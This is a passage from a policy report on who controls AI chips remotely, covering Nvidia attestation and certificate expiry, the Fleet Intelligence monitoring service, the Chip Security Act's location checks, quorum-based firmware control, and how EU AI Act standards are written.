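| Encrypted AI models that unlock only after a pass | Fail to start | The next time they need a pass |

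The last row could surprise an operator. Companies that own valuable models may encrypt them and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes such a system, which needs either a connection to Nvidia or a local copy of Nvidia's data. The template lists expired data among the conditions that should make the check fail. This is sensible for security, but it means a hospital's diagnostic model could stop because a certificate has expired, even though the hospital's GPUs are working properly.

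Any inventory should therefore include expiry dates. In Intel's example for a Blackwell GPU, the certificate that identifies the chip is valid until the end of 9999, but the certificates for its reference values expire in October and December 2027. Nvidia lists expired certificates as a cause of attestation errors. If these dates are typical, an owner who lost contact with Nvidia could still identify the chip, but within a year or two would have no valid reference values to check it against.

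Nvidia sells a partial remedy called Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. It is for sites with no outside connection or with strict rules on where data may go, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia, so Trust Outpost protects a government much better against a lost connection than against Nvidia refusing to deal with that government.

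It is less clear whether confidential computing itself would stop. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after attestation succeeds. On the H100, though, Gu and colleagues found that the user decides whether to put the GPU into its ready state after the verifier has reported. An owner who trusted their own hardware might therefore be able to keep using confidential computing without passing attestation. The simplest way to find out is to disconnect a test server from Nvidia's services for some months, restart it occasionally, and record what fails.

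The expiry of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates in 2026 is a useful precedent. Secure Boot lets a PC or server start only software signed with a key its firmware trusts. Most of these machines carried certificates Microsoft issued in 2011, two of which expired in June and another in October. Microsoft prepared replacements in 2023. It said machines without them would still start, because firmware normally ignores the expiry date, but could no longer receive security fixes for the earliest stage of start-up.

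These certificates affected many people who never chose Microsoft as a supplier. Many versions of Linux start through a small program that Microsoft signs, so a server can depend on the certificates without running Windows. One of the replacement certificates also needs approval from the machine's manufacturer, which holds its own key, and a manufacturer that has closed down is unlikely to give it. Owners of most PCs can install their own keys or switch Secure Boot off, but owners of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have no comparable way to replace Nvidia's key with their own.

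### Fleet Intelligence

So far these dependencies have come from Nvidia's technology. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, shows that the company can also increase its control by changing its terms of business.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an opt-in service to help data centre operators monitor the temperature, power use and errors of their GPUs, and said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that by early November Southeast Asian providers had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", to combat smuggling. A neocloud is a company that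 mainly rents out GPUs, so the requirement appears to leave out some foreign cloud companies, as well as ministries with their own servers.

Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date, no list of affected chips and no penalty for providers that decline, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small part of the total, since the company makes several million AI chips a year.

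Fleet Intelligence uses an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each server. It is easy to confuse what this program can do with what Nvidia could do through its signing key:

| | Fleet Intelligence agent | Firmware signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Where it has effect | On the server, outside the GPU | Inside the GPU |
| What it makes possible | Reading the GPU's condition and sending it to Nvidia | Changing how the GPU works |
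| What has to happen first | The operator installs the agent | The operator installs the new firmware, usually with a driver |
| Who can inspect the code | Anyone | Mostly Nvidia |
| How an owner can avoid it | Remove the agent | Keep the old firmware |

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code, so operators can check what it collects. There is no good reason to doubt this description, and the agent cannot slow a GPU down or switch it off. But a promise about the agent does not limit what firmware Nvidia might sign in future, so it should give little comfort to a government worried about firmware.

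The agent does give Nvidia information, which Nvidia can use when deciding whom to sell to. If a provider removes the agent, its GPUs will keep running, but it may not be able to get more. This pressure can work without any formal penalty. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, is ready to adopt the tool if that will help its customers there get approval for GPUs. New American rules on remote access to chips had just made that approval harder to get.

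Fleet Intelligence currently looks fairly weak as a tool against smuggling. The operator controls the server the agent runs on, and the agent's public source code, which lets operators check it for spying, also makes it easier to write a version that sends false reports. Attestation should make it much harder to fake a chip's identity, but within Fleet Intelligence it works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. A provider with older Hopper chips sends readings without that proof. Attestation also doesn't prove where a chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location partly from communication delays. Voltgrid News relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

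Nvidia can also learn about an owner's GPUs without Fleet Intelligence. When a customer uses its online attestation services, Nvidia collects the GPU's unique identity and the customer's internet address, which often gives a rough location. Nvidia says it uses this data to provide the service, keep it secure and fix faults, and promises to delete the data when it is no longer needed for these purposes. A country that made this attestation compulsory in its hospitals would still be sending a foreign company a fairly good list of the hospitals' GPUs.

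### Why vendors sign firmware anyway

The security argument for vendor signing is strong. A cloud company rents the same GPU to one customer after another, and firmware altered by an attacker could survive the server wipe between customers and spy on everyone who came later. Signature checks keep such firmware out, and blocks on old versions stop an attacker from bringing back a flaw Nvidia has fixed. There is also a case for central reference values, because if each data centre kept its own, an attacker who took over the data centre could change the firmware and the values together.

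Giving every owner a signing key, as on Jetson, would remove much of the dependence on Nvidia. This would suit a ministry that uses its own GPUs and mainly fears outsiders. It would work badly when the owner is the one being checked, because a smuggler with a signing key could write firmware that gives a false identity, and a dishonest cloud company could hide that it was reading its customers' data. Attestation is only useful to a regulator or a customer if someone other than the owner controls the key. The keyholder doesn't have to be Nvidia, but any new keyholder would need the skill to judge firmware and would become another target for thieves.

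Much of the dependence comes from the services around the key, and a government can reduce that part without weakening the signature check. It could require suppliers to leave copies of approved firmware and reference values within the country, with certificates that last as long as the hardware. A copy cut off from Nvidia would not include the latest revocations, so an attacker could exploit a version that Nvidia has since withdrawn. A hospital caught in a dispute between governments would probably be better off accepting that risk than losing the system altogether, but a cloud company with a thousand unknown customers may well not be.

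## Deciding who may hold remote control over chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports on, verifies or restricts how people use the chip. A law that requires one gives somebody new power over chips, even if the text never names the holder. The holder could be the vendor, a single government, a quorum (a group in which a set number of members must agree) or the chip's owner. Legislators need to choose the holder before engineers start the design, because a chip's root of trust is set at the factory and the chip may stay in use for five years or more.

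### Four possible holders

If a law doesn't specify who may hold remote control over chips, the chip vendor will probably keep it. Nvidia, for example, already signs the firmware for its GPUs and employs the people who understand it. But Nvidia has commercial interests, and it has to obey the US government, so a foreign country that trusts Nvidia with an off-switch is also trusting that government.

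A single government can act quickly, and its courts and legislature can supervise it, but that supervision mostly protects its own citizens. Kenyans can't vote in American elections, and a Kenyan hospital would struggle to challenge an American decision in time to keep its computers running. Ansari considers this objection more serious than any technical one, because many states will refuse to give one country that much leverage.

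A quorum spreads the power among several states or independent bodies, but it is slower and can deadlock. Owners are the least controversial holders, and some already track their own chips. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, monitors the location of its TPUs to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Owner control works well in cases like theft, where the owner is the likely victim, but badly when the owner is the suspect.

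| Holder | Most suitable for | Main danger | Who could stop an abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Security fixes | Uses the power commercially or on its government's orders | Its home government, or customers who have another supplier |
| One government | Finding smuggled chips | Cuts off foreign owners in a dispute | Its own courts and legislature |
| Quorum | Changes that could stop chips in many countries | Deadlock | Members who refuse to sign |
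| Owner | Theft and stocktaking | Reports falsely about itself | Nobody outside |

A law can also give different powers to different holders. The main American proposal would let the government observe chips abroad while leaving the vendor in charge of the firmware.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster and other cosponsors. In June 2026 he offered a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip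 to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names.

The Secretary can choose from four kinds of method:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another body the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips
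- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted server
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The company statements that the Act calls "attestations" are promises made by people and are unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce. Audits and company statements require no new chip function, but the location check does. The Act does not specify whether the vendor, the Commerce Department or a contractor would run the trusted server for that check. A drafter copying this provision should specify who would run it.

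Whichever method the Secretary chooses, Commerce would have the power to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. It could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. Since American companies design most of the world's AI chips, the record could become a fairly complete account of AI computing outside the United States. The Act does not direct Commerce to apply any of this to chips inside the United States. It applies existing export law's confidentiality rules to the information but sets no date for deleting it.

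The company statements also favour American cloud providers. Microsoft could vouch for its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would need the Secretary to declare it reliable, or have to accept audits or location checks. The Secretary may vary the requirements by region and by company. This may be justified because smuggling is more common in some places than others, but foreign governments can expect their own operators to face the stricter methods.

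The Act also makes some concessions to industry. The Secretary does not have to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, or apply the requirements to companies that only manufacture chips, though the Act does not clearly forbid either. The Secretary can waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

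### How the bill changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms. By mid-July 2025, a substitute text, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), offered a choice of audits, company statements, location checks or other methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

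The March text, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress, so a Secretary who dislikes the policy could weaken the requirement by recommending very little.

The timetable also became longer. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the June text would produce these deadlines:

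| Step | Deadline after enactment | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Requirement and final rule | One year | December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Last date to require those mechanisms | Two years after the study | December 2030 |

Rehman objects that these periods are too long and that "periodic" inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections often are. The objection about inspections seems right, and the rule would be easy to change. The deadlines are harder to judge. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every year or two, so a six-month delay lets many chips leave the country without any mechanism. But a rushed rule could force foreign customers to install software that few people have tested.

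The Act is not yet law. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The common text that negotiators released on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act. It goes to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for a final vote (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days (reported in AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed the June wording, so anyone relying on a provision should check it against the final bill.

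### Locating a chip by timing its replies

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature, which shows which chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip within a distance of

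d = 200 × t / 2 kilometres

A round trip of 20 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 2,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables take detours and both the network equipment and the signing add delay. These delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A rule that treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling would lead to false accusations against many people with slow internet connections. The June text sensibly allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before anyone has to report a failure.

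Whether 2,000 kilometres is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. A circle of that size around Singapore just reaches the Chinese island of Hainan, so a 20-millisecond reply would not quite rule China out, but an 8-millisecond reply would, because it shrinks the circle to 800 kilometres. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. The server would have to be very near the chip and receive the reply within about 1.4 milliseconds. Using several servers also helps, because the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

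Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. This is a small sum for the industry, since $1 million buys only about 33 accelerators at $30,000 each.

Location checks can also reveal less than people fear, because the Act's purpose requires only knowing whether a chip is outside the prohibited countries. A statute could therefore forbid the server's operator to keep anything more precise. But the same check becomes an off-switch if the firmware keeps the chip from running until the chip passes, so the law has to specify what may happen when a chip fails.

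### The dispute over kill switches

The June text provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area. This clause means only that the Act does not oblige the Secretary to require such mechanisms. It leaves the Secretary's powers under other export laws untouched, and it doesn't stop a vendor from building a kill switch voluntarily.

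This gap matters more in the later stage of the Act, when the Secretary must study methods for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips and may then require stronger mechanisms. A court might well decide that the exclusion still applies, but a drafter who wants to be sure should write that the Secretary "may not require, under this or any other Act" a mechanism that can disable or slow a chip remotely.

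Supporters mostly point to the scale of smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and argues that the Commerce Department's export control agency cannot keep up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to senators on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Responding to smuggling does not require a kill switch. If Commerce learned quickly that a reseller's chips had disappeared, it could stop the next shipment to that reseller, although it would not get the missing chips back.

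Huang prepared to tell the senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to firms that diverted them, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that any built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which a researcher soon found a flaw. His argument is strong against kill switches but much weaker against location checks, because a server that times a chip's reply gains no control over the chip. Nvidia has also made Fleet Intelligence a condition for some foreign providers, so it can hardly object to all reporting.

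The Semiconductor Industry Association doubts that tracking is feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already work on H100 chips. It also answers a letter in which trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. Companies can't validate anything at that scale until they deploy it, so this condition would postpone the law indefinitely. Foster's November 2026 account of what Nvidia told him privately also suggests that tracking is feasible. The feasibility objection now looks weak. Industry's better argument is that foreign customers may buy from someone else, a risk the waiver is meant to address.

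In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator, citing unnamed American experts, said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also pointed to American proposals to make tracking compulsory. It published no evidence that the H20 had these functions, and Nvidia denied that it did.

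The worry behind the accusation is more reasonable than the accusation itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that it may be possible to write firmware that stops existing accelerators from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews permission. Nvidia could sign such firmware. Owners could refuse to install it for as long as they could manage without updates, but buyers still have to trust Nvidia not to release it. Every American bill on the subject makes that trust harder to win, even those that exclude kill switches.

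The exclusion may not be permanent. Reuters reported that before the Act's introduction, Foster planned to pair tracking with a rule that would stop unlicensed chips from starting. The bill left out that rule, but Newsroom America reports that he wants to bring back a form of it in 2027, through licences for operating advanced GPUs that someone would verify before a chip could connect. These licences would in practice be a kill switch, because the licensing authority could disable a chip by declining to renew its licence.

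### A chip that enforces shared rules

If some country or treaty does eventually want chips to enforce rules, it has to find a holder that the others will accept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design called flexHEG that several states could control together. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor.
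2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, sign it or count it.
3. The guarantee processor produces signed claims about the chip's use. For example, it could confirm that a company trained a model with less than some amount of computing, without revealing the model.
4. If the holders want enforcement as well, the guarantee processor applies a set of rules and blocks work that breaks them.
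5. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance have authorised them.

Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could control the rules. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that each state can check it for hidden functions. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the chip's secret keys and can disable the chip permanently. The designers keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

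A flexHEG chip could require firmware updates, which may be optional on an Intel server chip or a phone. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might block the chip unless it receives an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would keep security fixes and rules current, but the chips would stop if the parties could not agree on an update or if enough of them refused to sign one. The proposal includes a category of "irrevocably allowed workloads", and a hospital's diagnostic models would be good candidates for it.

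Governments would have to wait years for flexHEG chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their leading products, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI. If designers started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding the parts to existing accelerators would be quicker but probably less secure. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, and 5% where regulations required the hardware.

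### The arithmetic of a quorum

A chip can enforce quorum control with ordinary digital signatures. It could store five public keys, for example, and refuse any update not signed by at least three of the key holders. The chip must also protect this rule from ordinary updates, or the vendor could remove it. Petrie and Aarne would allow different approval requirements for different kinds of update, so a security fix might need two signatures and a change to the quorum might need four.

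Suppose each of the five holders has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt over some period, whether through bribery, hacking or pressure from a government. If these chances are independent, the probability that exactly k holders are corrupt is

P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k holders out of five. Someone can abuse a three-of-five rule if three, four or five holders are corrupt:

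P(3) + P(4) + P(5) = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.9%

With a single key, the risk is 10%. Requiring all five signatures lowers it to one in 100,000, but then one absent holder blocks every update. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, again independently, the probability that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

| Signatures needed | Chance of an abusive update | Chance of a blocked update |
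|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how likely real key holders are to be corrupted or unavailable. The pattern holds for other small percentages.

The harm from a blocked update depends on what the chip does without it. An ordinary chip keeps running its old firmware and misses a security fix, but a chip that requires regular updates stops working. Under a five-of-five rule, a single corrupt holder could shut these chips down by refusing to sign. The chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 41%, so requiring unanimity is less safe than it looks. Under a three-of-five rule, three holders would have to refuse. A treaty should state whether chips keep running when the holders disagree. Letting them run protects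 hospitals and other users, but it makes new restrictions harder to impose.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppose two of the five holders answer to the same government and always act together. If the pair is corrupt (10%), only one of the other three has to join it (27.1%). If the pair is honest, all three others have to be corrupt (0.1%):

0.1 × 0.271 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 2.8%

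One shared loyalty has tripled the risk, and if three holders answer to the same government, the risk is back to 10% and the other two add no protection. A shared technical weakness can be worse, because no threshold protects against it. If all five store their keys in the same product, and that product has a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes every key, the risk of abuse is at least 2% even if all five must agree.

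If all five holders were always absent together, their absences would block a five-of-five rule only 10% of the time, compared with 41% if their absences were independent. But they would also block a three-of-five rule 10% of the time, compared with 0.9%.

A statute or treaty should specify who may hold keys, as well as how many signatures an update needs. Nvidia and the US Commerce Department would be poor choices for two of the five key holders, since the department can regulate the company. The holders should also have separate technical advisers. If all five sign whatever Nvidia tells them is a harmless fix, Nvidia still has sole control in practice.

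### What is ready to use

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that engineers have work to do but need no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. The ratings most relevant to remote control are:

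| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Location by timing, in software | Near-term |
| Location built into hardware, with strong protection against tampering | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
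| Approval of training runs by several parties' keys | Speculative |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on published work, and chip companies may have got further in private. The rating for software location already looks slightly cautious, given the prototypes on H100s and the location estimates in Fleet Intelligence.

Off-switches for chips are closer to working than methods of sharing control over those switches, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a quorum will make remote control safe. Ansari describes one design, by Petrie, that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which halts part of it when a licence runs out. At some 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Another scheme would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. If a legislature requires an off-switch before shared control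 is ready, the vendor or its home government will control it because nobody else can. Ansari advises governments to fund the research instead of passing laws that assume it will succeed.

Some shared control may be possible sooner than the table suggests, because the speculative rating is for approving individual training runs. Approving firmware is simpler and happens far less often. Cryptographers have known for decades how to split a private key so that several holders must cooperate to sign, and the chip can verify the result as it would an ordinary signature. The organisation that manages the internet's domain names already needs at least three of seven designated people to unlock the equipment that holds its master signing key. A chip maker could adopt a similar arrangement for a new generation of chips with little or no change to the hardware. The arrangement would be less convincing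 for chips already in use, because Nvidia has held the whole key from the start and could not easily prove that it had destroyed every copy.

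## Keeping public control over technical standards

A treaty can require three of five key holders to approve each firmware update, but somebody has to specify how a chip counts their signatures. Legislatures usually leave such details to technical standards. In the EU, private bodies write many of these standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one can sell its product without separately proving that the product complies with the law. Public authorities can accept or reject the finished text, but they have little power to rewrite it.

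### The path of one standard

The AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those for selecting job applicants, to have a quality management system. Such a system consists of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. The draft standard for these procedures is prEN 18286. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers chips and firmware, are developed in the same way.

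In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards on ten aspects of AI, including quality management. It amended the request in 2025, after the AI Act became law. Member countries vote on such requests before the Commission sends them, and CEN and CENELEC can refuse them.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National bodies appoint its experts, but in the working groups these experts speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. The officials explain the law to the experts but do not vote or write the text.

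Large American companies pushed for prEN 18286 to start from ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on managing AI, according to an unnamed committee member quoted in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory. The dispute over the starting text delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

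The draft went to public enquiry in autumn 2025. In an enquiry, the national bodies collect comments from anyone and then vote. JTC 21 normally revises the draft in response, and the national bodies hold a formal vote, in which they can only accept or reject the revised draft.

Under the internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC, a standard passes if at least 55% of the national bodies that vote are in favour and those in favour represent at least 65% of the voting countries' population. Abstentions don't count towards either figure. Since 2023, EU law has allowed only national bodies from the European Economic Area to make decisions on standards that the Commission requests, though British experts can still help draft them.

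Suppose all 29 of these bodies vote (the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland), representing about 456 million people. Germany and France, with 152 million between them, vote against:

Bodies in favour: 27 / 29 = 93%

Population in favour: (456 − 152) / 456 = 66.7%

The standard narrowly passes. If Austria, with 9 million people, also votes against it, the share in favour by population falls slightly below 65% and the standard fails, although 26 of the 29 bodies support it. An abstention can also defeat it. If Austria votes in favour but Italy, with 59 million people, abstains, the total population counted falls to 397 million and the share in favour to 61.7%. A company that wanted to block a standard would therefore do well to focus on the national committees of a few large countries.

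The Commission then assesses the standard. For AI it relies on its own staff, though in other fields it has used consultants from the accountancy firm EY. The staff use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that other people can repeat the tests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials did a trial assessment of all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together.

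If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference number and title, but not its text, in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies may still prove compliance in another way, but Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* points out that this is often costly. Most will therefore probably follow the standard.

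| Step | Who can change the text | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission and member countries | Member countries, or CEN and CENELEC |
| Drafting | JTC 21's experts | National delegations to JTC 21 |
| Public enquiry | JTC 21's experts, after comments from anyone | National bodies |
| Formal vote | Nobody | National bodies |
| Assessment | CEN and CENELEC, if the Commission wants corrections | The Commission |
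| Citation | Nobody, though the Commission can exclude parts | The Commission |
| After citation | CEN and CENELEC, by revising it | The Commission, after an objection from a member country or the European Parliament |

The Commission has more influence than the table shows, because JTC 21 knows that the Commission can refuse to cite its standards. The Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001 changed the draft long before any vote. The European Parliament has no comparable influence during drafting and can object only after citation.

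### What the EU court decided

In two cases the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had to decide whether privately written standards count as law.

The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice if it had the power to interpret the harmonised standard covering such stone. In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it did, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting, monitoring and approving such standards.

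The Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not determine whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. The same reasoning should help a hospital whose servers meet every cited standard but fail to do what the supplier promised.

In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. Fortuna (2024) reported in Euronews that the ruling threatened a lucrative business for the standards bodies, which sell most of their texts. But the ruling is about what the Commission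 must disclose on request, and it did not abolish the standards bodies' copyright or order them to publish everything free of charge.

Both rulings concern finished standards. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect before it is cited, so the rulings give the public no right to see drafts, minutes or lists of participants. On this reading, people gain the right to read a standard only when it is too late to influence it.

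### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others described as taking part, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
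|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European firms seemed to have one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The researchers could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told them that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the search missed 57 of them, and the share of companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%. The search also seems likely to have favoured consultants, because those looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to mention the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect such a bias. A corporate majority is therefore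 plausible, but the study does not prove it.

The Commission's account has changed. In its answers to the campaigners in January 2025, it acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. By February 2026 it was citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched the survey in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not say how many people had responded. The finding depends heavily on who the independents are, since self-employed consultants might choose that label, and consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them.

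The figures for national committees are more reliable, because a few countries publish their membership lists. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In the United Kingdom, over half of the 89 members came from industry and just two came from civil society. In France, which has one of the largest populations in the population-weighted vote, civil society made up 4% of the committee. Multinationals can also join the committee in every country where they have an office. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments while working for the same company.

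None of this shows that companies have weakened a particular standard. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms and receives EU funding, leads the working group responsible for prEN 18286, and the big companies did not get ISO/IEC 42001 adopted unchanged. Comparing successive drafts to see whose comments were accepted would be a better test, but outsiders can't do that while the drafts and minutes are confidential.

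### The Ombudsman case

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took this problem to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. These rules would resemble those for the Commission's own expert groups.

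The European Commission replied that it did not hold the experts' affiliations, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that expert-group rules would not work here, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. This is a good argument against copying all of the rules, but it hardly counts against disclosure, since a company's engineer could say who employs them and stay on the committee.

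The two sides also describe the confidentiality rules differently. The campaigners quote the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission's reply gives a fuller, narrower version of the rule, which applies when people use information that is not in the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. However, one participant told the campaigners about feeling unable to discuss even who was on the committee.

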